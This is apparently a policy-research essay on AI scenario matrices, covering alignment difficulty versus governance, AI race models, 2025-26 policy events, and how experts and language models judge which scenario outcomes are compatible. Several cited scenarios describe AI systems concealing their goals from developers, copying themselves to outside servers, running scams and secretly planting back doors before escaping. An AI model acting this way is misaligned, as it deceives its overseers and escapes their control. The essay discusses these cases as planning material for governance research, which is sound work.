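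Looking only at good outcomes misleads in the opposite direction. Among the safe futures, governance is strong in 83 percent of those with hard alignment and 56 percent of those with easy alignment. A set of hopeful scenarios can therefore make hard alignment seem to produce strong governance, because most futures with hard alignment and weak governance end badly and are left out.

The security axis in the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios measures achieved safety. Across the five scenarios, the scores for security and global cooperation have a correlation of about 0.69, calculated in the same way as for the 2023 set. The Office explains that global safety standards require cooperation, but adds that poor security could also prompt cooperation. The scores therefore don't show whether hard alignment strengthens or weakens governance.

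CFG comes closer to separating alignment from governance. One of its nine questions is whether anyone knows an alignment method that still works when humans can no longer give AI accurate feedback. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts development of the most advanced models. But whether researchers have found a method by a given date depends partly on the time and money governments and companies gave them.

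### When failures are visible

In "Augmented Growth", one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, dangerous AI incidents lead to better technical safety and closer international cooperation. By 2030 the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, share safety standards for the most capable systems. But compliance is partial, and governments increasingly suspect one another of evading the rules.

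The scenario has the top score for both security and cooperation. A grid of achieved safety would place it beside futures where alignment was never very hard, but it might belong at the hard end of a grid of difficulty, since early failures helped bring about the standards.

The "Diplomacy" scenario by Özcan and colleagues suggests that a warning has to be easy to understand before policymakers will act on it. In 2026 a developer publishes research showing that one of its models sought power and nearly copied itself to an outside server. The research alarms experts, but few policymakers pay attention. Then in late 2027 Nova, an AI agent with millions of users, copies itself to rented servers and runs online scams. It makes only about $140,000 before the authorities and its developer shut it down, but within weeks AI safety is at the top of the diplomatic agenda. The US President calls for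 a pause in deployment, and countries pool money for alignment research.

Despite the alarm, developers soon go back to building more capable models. In 2029 one company warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release, and asks for a ban that also covers models used internally. The United States and China agree only to restrict public releases and large open models, because neither will risk falling behind.

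The scenario's two endings go against the idea that harder alignment brings stronger governance. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers learn to detect and reliably prevent deception in AI systems, and dozens of countries then sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. In "Unstable Pause", alignment research falls behind, partly because new models no longer reason in readable text. The restrictions on release make this worse by keeping outside researchers away from the models they need to study. Governments can't agree on how to verify a full pause, and in 2031 the two powers start loosening their restrictions.

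The stronger agreement therefore comes in the ending where alignment proves easier. This makes sense because a regulator can require developers to use a safety technique only if one exists. Hard alignment could help start negotiations but also make them harder to finish.

### When safety slows developers down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

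Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n if there are n teams. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so

s = µ/(en),

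or s = 1 if µ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With µ set to 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. So does information about rivals' capabilities, because a leading team that knows a rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger, because mainly weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win.

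Armstrong and colleagues did not include alignment difficulty as a separate quantity, but their model can represent it if full safety reduces a team's capability by k units instead of 1. The teams then choose a safety level of s = µ/(ken). With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero when k is 1, 50 percent when k is 2, and 75 percent when k is 4. If hard alignment means that safety reduces capability more, competing teams will choose less safety.

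Hard alignment could also mean that even careful developers sometimes fail. If full precautions worked only 80 percent of the time, the expected gain and loss from cutting safety would both shrink by a fifth, so the teams would choose the same safety level s as before, although disaster would be more likely. In this model, hard alignment therefore makes teams less careful only when safety slows them down.

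*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rival economies, arguing that if alignment slows the growth of capability, competition pushes alignment towards the minimum. The pressure would be weaker if customers strongly preferred well-aligned models, since safety would then help developers compete.

These models show what competitors would do without an agreement, but not whether governments would step in. A worse race could give governments more reason to do so.

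### Whether greater danger slows a race

A visible failure may do little to slow a race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A frightening incident could even speed up the race if developers think they are more likely to succeed than their rivals. It would slow the race only if it changed the rewards, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

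Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result because the two firms in their model can observe and respond to each other. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 to 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms may race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety once they have caught up with it.

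Hard alignment could bring both a higher risk of disaster, which favours pacing, and slower safety progress, which favours racing. Suppose the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them (α = 2 and β = 1 in the model). The firms can't sustain pacing if the risk is below 1 − g, and constant racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is above 2(1 − g). Between these values, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

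| What changes | Speed of safety progress | Risk rate | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | Racing or pacing |
| AI is more dangerous | 0.5 | 1.2 | Pacing |
| Safety research is slower | 0.1 | 0.8 | Racing |
| Both | 0.1 | 1.2 | Racing or pacing |

When both change, the effects on the firms cancel out. Two experts could therefore use the same model and disagree about whether hard alignment brings restraint, if one thinks of hard alignment as danger and the other thinks of it as slow research.

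If alignment research would make no progress even with more time, there may be little reason to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a period in which AI increasingly takes over AI research. A month of delay gives people time to learn how to make later systems safer, but also exposes the world to existing systems for another month. If nobody learns anything, delay only adds risk. The case for slowing down may therefore be strongest when alignment is hard but researchers are making progress.

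### When failures stay hidden

A failure that nobody notices can't prompt a government to act. In the Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" scenario, the leading AI system develops its own goals during training and conceals them. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. People dismiss the danger partly because of this deception and partly because of an arms race, so the scenario can't show how much each contributes.

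Reporting rules also affect what people see. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident influences which events organisations monitor, report and investigate. The AI Incident Database includes cases where AI nearly caused harm, while recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to harm. A narrow definition could easily miss the back doors that Nova secretly inserted into its developer's systems and left unused for months before its escape.

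Visible and hidden failures can cancel each other out in a two-by-two matrix. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that failures are visible in half of the hard cases:

| Alignment | Failures | Share of futures | Chance of strong governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Visible | 25% | 80% |
| Hard | Hidden | 25% | 20% |
| Easy | Few | 50% | 50% |

Governance is strong in half of the futures with hard alignment and half of those with easy alignment, so the axes are statistically independent. Each cell of the matrix has a probability of 25 percent, and a team that checked the axes for correlation would find none and approve them. But the matrix leaves out visibility, the uncertainty that matters most. When alignment is hard, visibility raises the chance of strong governance from 20 to 80 percent.

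The zero correlation is also sensitive to how often failures are visible. If better monitoring made failures visible in three quarters of the hard cases, the chance of strong governance across all hard cases would rise to 65 percent and the correlation would be about 0.15. If failures were visible in only a quarter of them, the chance would fall to 35 percent and the correlation would be about −0.15. Two experts may therefore disagree about the sign of the correlation because they disagree about how often failures are visible.

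The 20 percent figure assumes that something besides a lack of warning makes strong governance less likely, such as pressure to save money on safety when nobody can see the danger. If hidden failures only made hard alignment look easy, the chance of strong governance would be 50 percent, the same as when alignment is easy.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, including some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill and asked experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Warnings and political compromise seem to explain the law better than any AI disaster. The law may also make failures more visible, so governance can affect visibility as well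 as respond to it.

The US federal government relied on voluntary arrangements. *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let a government agency test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. An executive order followed on 2 June. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August and agreed to a voluntary framework.

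The same edition of Nolan's newsletter covered OpenAI's account of how autonomous agents had coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Covering the two events together does not show that one caused the other. The government had already arranged tests and issued its order before the August meeting. The incident may have added urgency, but showing this would require evidence about how officials reached their decision.

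The framework was also confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish it. Confidential reviews can help officials find dangerous behaviour, but secret results can't create the public alarm that drives policy in "Diplomacy".

The clearest response to concerns about alignment came from developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the call, and that over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in an open letter to support international work on the tools a slowdown would require. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

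On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a commitment to safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The companies could therefore publicly support a slowdown and sign the accord without having to slow down.

Gan's model suggests why this omission matters. In it, three competing developers pass through the modelled period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If the developers instead kept racing but each raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance would fall only to about 54 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition to fit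 it. The results are therefore better evidence about incentives than about the level of risk.

International action was weaker still. In May, countries in the G7, a group of large democracies, updated a framework for developers to report their safety practices. The leaders' statements in June did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI that autumn, but their governments have published too little about the talks to show whether any AI failure prompted them.

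Public opinion cannot easily explain the timing of these decisions, because support for rules existed well before the events of 2026. The Government Office for Science cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which most Britons thought regulation was lagging behind the technology. That support was much milder than the backlash CFG considered as a possible driver of a treaty, in which over 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely.

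This evidence concerns how people respond when they believe alignment is hard. It cannot establish the effect of alignment difficulty itself, because every government faces much the same technology and nobody can compare a country where alignment is hard with one where it is easy. The distinction matters when failures stay hidden, since people may then believe alignment is easier than it is.

### Which cells survive

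The three mechanisms have different effects on a grid of alignment difficulty against governance response:

| Main mechanism | More likely cells | Less likely cells |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures prompt action | Hard with strong governance, easy with weak governance | Hard with weak governance, easy with strong governance |
| Costly safety makes competitors resist restraint | Hard with weak governance, easy with strong governance | Hard with strong governance, easy with weak governance |
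| Hidden failures make hard alignment look easy | No change | No change |

None of these arguments is strong enough to rule out a cell of the matrix. Governments might regulate easily aligned AI because criminals misuse it, or fail to regulate dangerous AI because they distrust one another. It is also unclear whether hard alignment makes strong governance more or less likely, so a team has little reason to drop any of the four combinations.

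The cell with hard alignment and weak governance needs the most care, because it covers two situations. If failures are hidden, a government could prepare by paying for better monitoring and requiring developers to report near misses. If everyone can see the failures but nobody will slow down first, more monitoring of those failures would add little. The government would do better to work on an agreement that binds all the leading developers and lets each one check that the others comply.

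## Can people and models judge which outcomes go together?

Every method for handling coupled axes relies on someone's judgement about whether two outcomes go together. Planners who look for independent axes have to recognise independence, those who remove combinations have to judge which pairs of outcomes are compatible, and those who build a probability model have to estimate how strongly outcomes are linked. Psychologists have tested how well people make such judgements, and climate researchers have compared some of them with calculations.

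### When a story seems likelier than its parts

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a July 1982 survey of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average answers were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

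An invasion and a diplomatic break together can't be more likely than the break alone, because relations are suspended in every future where both happen. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy when people make it after seeing both statements. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the group that read about an invasion had a reason to expect the break, and gave the two events together more than three times the probability that the other group gave the break alone.

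Another experiment shows that the link between two events causes much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a health survey had picked a man at random, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58 percent wrongly chose the second. When the statement about age referred to an unrelated man, only 29 percent made the mistake.

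Some cells in a matrix are easier to explain than others. "Fast progress with one dominant developer" has a simple causal explanation, which is that AI could speed up the leader's research. "Fast progress with several developers" takes more explaining. A team that estimates the cells one at a time will probably give the first too much probability, and may then infer from its estimates a stronger link between the axes than it actually believes exists.

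Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. Suppose a team gives a visible AI disaster a 20 percent chance and thinks governments would respond strongly in 80 percent of such cases. The chance of a disaster followed by a strong response is then 16 percent, but someone with the 80 percent in mind may well say 30 percent.

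Expertise gives limited protection against judging a combination more likely than one of its parts. Across five medical problems, an average of 91 percent of the physicians who compared the options directly ranked an unlikely symptom as less likely than that symptom together with a typical one. Training in statistics helped only when the question made it obvious that one option included the other, and even then 36 percent of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error.

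Some psychologists argue that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make the answers less foolish and may explain part of the effect. But when Tversky and Kahneman let students bet real money on a sequence of dice rolls, 65 percent picked a sequence that could win only if a shorter one on offer also won. Tversky and Kahneman themselves make a fairer criticism, that they designed the problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people go wrong in ordinary work.

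People did much better when the parts of a combination clashed. The conjunction fallacy nearly disappeared when they judged a man who is bored by music and plays jazz as a hobby. This suggests that planners can trust a panel more to spot contradictions than to say which of several believable combinations is most likely.

Small changes to the question also helped. In a version of the health survey that asked for estimates, the share of students who gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone fell from 65 to 11 percent:

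| What the students estimated | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, including the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, including the number over 55 | 11% |

A scenario team can copy the last version by imagining 100 futures and deciding how many have fast progress, say 40, and how many have one dominant developer, say 30. It then decides how many have both. That number can't exceed 30, and it would be 12 if the axes were independent, so any number from 13 to 30 implies a positive link.

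### Asking for a correlation

Asking people how likely two outcomes are to occur together seems to be among the worst ways to assess dependence. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking about it in two experiments. Asking for the correlation directly gave the most accurate answers. People also found this easiest, and their answers varied less and were mathematically consistent.

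The participants were business students with some training in statistics, according to Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*. They judged pairs such as height and weight, or a share price and a stock index, for which the researchers could calculate the true correlation. Werner and colleagues reviewed these experiments along with others, and the main methods compare as follows:

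| What the expert is asked | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| What is the correlation? | Most accurate, and consistent |
| How strong is the link, on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive? | Accurate and consistent |
| If one person is taller than another, how likely is it that they are also heavier? | Reasonably accurate, rarely inconsistent |
| If one quantity is above its median, how likely is it that the other is too? | Fourth of six for accuracy, often inconsistent |
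| How likely is it that both quantities are in the lowest part of their range? | Least accurate, often implying impossible correlations |

The fourth question resembles the test recommended earlier for a pair of axes, which asks for the chance of a clear leader if progress is fast and again if it is slow. A team can still use that test, because it leads directly to probabilities for the four cells, but shouldn't rely on it alone. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers to several kinds of question can improve the estimate. In another experiment that Werner and colleagues describe, experts' conditional probabilities became much more consistent when they had a table of joint probabilities to fill in. For two axes, that table is the matrix with its row and column totals.

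Werner and colleagues also think that researchers have neglected a very simple question: how likely is it that both quantities will fall on the same side of their medians? For a matrix split at the medians, the answer is the total probability of the two matching cells. If that total is q, the correlation in the bell-shaped model is

r = sin(π(q − 1/2)).

An answer of 67 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and 80 percent to about 0.8. An expert who puts the correlation between speed and concentration at 0.8 but expects the two to match only 65 percent of the time has given incompatible answers and should reconsider them.

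The evidence for asking people directly for correlations is inconclusive. Some researchers found that even trained statisticians struggled to estimate correlations from a scatterplot. In a study of air pollution in Alabama, 14 experts worked with two versions of a model. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but conditional questions did better on average across both versions. Many of the experiments also used students and simple pairs like height and weight, which everyone has seen in thousands of people, whereas nobody has seen advanced AI arrive in even two worlds.

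Skill at judging which outcomes go together seems to depend largely on feedback. Weather forecasters, who regularly find out how their predictions turned out, improve at judging correlations. AI forecasters get feedback on how fast capabilities advance, but hardly any on how that speed affects the number of developers. People who forecast single quantities well may not be good at judging how those quantities are linked. In one study of rainfall, the experts who were best at forecasting single quantities were not the best at judging how two quantities were linked.

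A team could therefore test its experts on correlations it can measure, such as how closely the training compute of published models tracks their benchmark scores, or how closely a country's AI investment tracks its number of leading laboratories. In the rainfall study, weighting experts by their scores on questions of this kind produced better estimates than any individual did. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging over more experts and over more methods both improved estimates of correlation, with diminishing returns.

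Experts' estimates of a correlation can be accurate enough to decide whether a matrix is usable but much too rough to rule out an extreme future. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the experts say 0.8, the team would keep all four cells of a median-split matrix at either value. But the same error makes a future that is extremely high on one axis and extremely low on the other look dozens of times less likely than it is.

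Strict removal by pairs is sensitive to error in another way. Suppose a panel wrongly rejects 5 percent of the pairs that really are compatible, and that its mistakes are independent. A possible future survives only if the panel accepts every pair in it:

| Number of axes | Pairs in each combination | Chance that a possible future survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 10 | 60% |
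| 9 | 36 | 16% |
| 14 | 91 | 1% |

With nine axes, a panel that correctly accepts 95 percent of compatible pairs would still rule out most of the possible futures. Teams with many axes should reject only the pairs they are nearly certain are incompatible.

### What climate researchers could check

The best-documented practical tests come from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios built around four storylines. These roughly form a two-by-two matrix, with one axis for whether the world becomes more global or more regional and the other for whether it puts economic growth or the environment first.

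Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied cross-impact balance to these storylines. They scored the internal consistency of the published storylines and of a very large number of other combinations of the same elements. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, although they appear in the matrix as equals. The analysis also showed that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

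The missing future is the more useful finding, because a check that only removed weak storylines would have left policymakers with fewer futures and no warning about the missing one. But cross-impact scores are also judgements, so the study tested whether the storylines agreed with a set of beliefs about the world, and those beliefs could be wrong.

*Telling better stories* (Kemp-Benedict, 2012) concluded that the method should be useful for building the next round of climate scenarios, and researchers later applied it to them. The framework for those scenarios crosses how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions (challenges to mitigation) with how hard it would be to cope with a warmer climate (challenges to adaptation). Researchers surveyed 25 experts to identify 13 factors behind these challenges, such as trends in population or technology. They used judgements from 19 experts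 to rank about 1.5 million combinations of outcomes for these factors by consistency, and studied the top 1,000.

In 2014, Rozenberg and colleagues instead ran a model of the world economy many times with different assumptions, placed each run on the grid of challenges to mitigation and adaptation, and looked for the assumptions that runs in the same area had in common. The axes are results of the model, so nobody has to judge whether high challenges to mitigation go with high challenges to adaptation. If few runs land in a cell, the modellers can check why.

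Modelling teams later found an implausible pairing when they combined the framework's five societies with different limits on warming. None of their models could keep warming to about 2°C in a society marked by regional rivalry, with weak cooperation and slow technological progress, so they left that cell empty. The main scenarios that climate scientists went on to use pair the rivalrous society with high emissions, and the 2°C limit with a more cooperative and sustainable society.

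Even this doesn't prove the pairing is impossible. A model may find no solution because its developers left out a technology or limited how high a carbon price could go. But when several teams with different models all find no solution, and can identify the assumptions responsible, a planner has better grounds for leaving a cell empty than a workshop vote would provide.

AI has nothing comparable to climate-economy models, which several teams have built independently using decades of data about energy use, fuel costs, land and population. None of the models of AI progress described earlier uses a description of a whole society to calculate how many states will reach the frontier or how governments will respond. Researchers could model parts of the problem, such as how many companies could afford to train a frontier model if costs grew at a given rate. For openness and governance, planners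 will have to rely mostly on judgement for now.

### Language models as judges

Language models could make the judging much faster. Ross and Ross's matrix for Germany's energy transition had 15 factors with three possible states each. That makes 210 ordered pairs of factors and 1,890 scores, so a human panel that spent one minute on each score would need more than 31 hours.

Ross and Ross had a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts in fields such as energy policy and public acceptance. They told the experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly. For each score, the simulated panel argued, recorded its dissent, and settled on a number and a level of confidence. A reader can look up the reason behind any score in the project's transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. This is rarely possible with a human workshop.

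They did not compare the scores with a human panel's. Their robustness tests can't replace that comparison, because the model generated both the scores and the confidence levels that determine how far most of the scores vary in the tests. A wrong score with a high confidence level would barely change.

Five experts played by one model are also not independent, because they share the same training and so probably share many of the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging the five is worth about as much as 1.2 independent judges. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts instead. That would probably help, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

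*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) develops scenarios of human technology 1,000 years from now, as a guide to what signs of alien technology astronomers might look for. For each pair of outcomes, Anthropic's model Claude wrote short arguments for and against the two being consistent. The researchers then reviewed and corrected the arguments and gave each pair a final score from 0 to 3.

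Their first table covered the economy, politics and society:

| | Economy, politics and society | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 16 | 360 |
| Pairs judged | 20 | 113 |
| Score needed to keep a pair | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Pairs removed | 8 | 50 |
| Combinations left | 3 | 11 |

One of the eight pairs removed from the first table combined rule by a single actor with a society organised through equal, horizontal relationships. Removing the eight pairs eliminated 13 of the 16 combinations, including every future in which nobody rules. Some political theorists would object to that exclusion, and restoring a pair or two might bring such a future back. The researchers also used a stricter cut-off for technology than for politics, so the number of remaining futures partly reflects how many they could handle.

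Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that the model saved them significant time but made some erroneous assessments, which is evidence that unsupervised judgements need checking. Their agreement with the model is not an independent check on how often it was right, because they read its arguments before deciding. A fluent argument for consistency could have persuaded them to keep a pair they would otherwise have rejected.

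Newer models are more capable than the ones in both studies and would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but that doesn't solve the problem of shared sources. A model trained on *AI 2027* and hundreds of discussions of it may judge that fast progress goes with a US–China race because people have often written that it does. A model's developer also has a commercial interest in some of the answers, such as whether open-weight models go with danger, so a team would be wise to use models from several companies, including at least one with open weights.

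### A blind test for AI scenarios

AI scenario builders can't yet check their judgements against a model of the world, but they can test whether different judges agree. Several panels would fill in the same matrix without seeing one another's answers, and the organisers would compare which combinations of outcomes each panel's answers allow.

GO-Science's five axes from 2023 would make a good first test, since they have only 40 pairs of outcomes. At two minutes a pair, a panel would finish in 80 minutes. The organisers could recruit three human panels from different backgrounds, such as AI developers, security officials and economists, and add panels of language models from different companies. Every panel would need the same definitions of the outcomes. Otherwise, two panels might disagree about "open access" only because one of them is thinking of chip supply.

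Each panel member should answer alone before any discussion, so that a confident speaker can't decide the answer for everyone. Asking for a reason for each answer and a reason it might be wrong would also help. Schweizer used reasons and contrary evidence this way when estimating the range of possible US electricity demand in 2050. Panels should judge how strong each link is and, separately, whether the pair of outcomes is impossible, because the experiments suggest that people are better at spotting contradictions.

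The organisers then apply the same rule for removing combinations to every panel's answers. Suppose two panels each keep 13 of the 32 combinations, as GO-Science did. Two random selections of 13 would share about five, so an overlap of five or six would be no better than chance, but ten would be impressive. Real panels can overlap more easily than random selections because rejecting one pair removes eight combinations. A computer could provide a fairer baseline by repeatedly rejecting the same number of pairs at random and recording the overlap.

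If the human panels agree with one another and the models agree with them, a team could reasonably let models do the first round of judging on larger matrices. If the human panels agree with one another but the models disagree with them, the team should find out why before using the models. If the human panels differ from one another as much as they differ from the models, the models would be no worse than people, but nobody should delete a future based on one panel's judgment, whether human or model.

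Agreement between the panels wouldn't prove them right, since they may all have learned from the same few books and forecasts. If one panel rejects a combination and another keeps it, the combination should stay in the set, with both panels' reasons beside it. The organisers could also repeat the test after a year with new panels. The best AI systems change every few months, so some combinations that looked impossible the first time may have happened by then.
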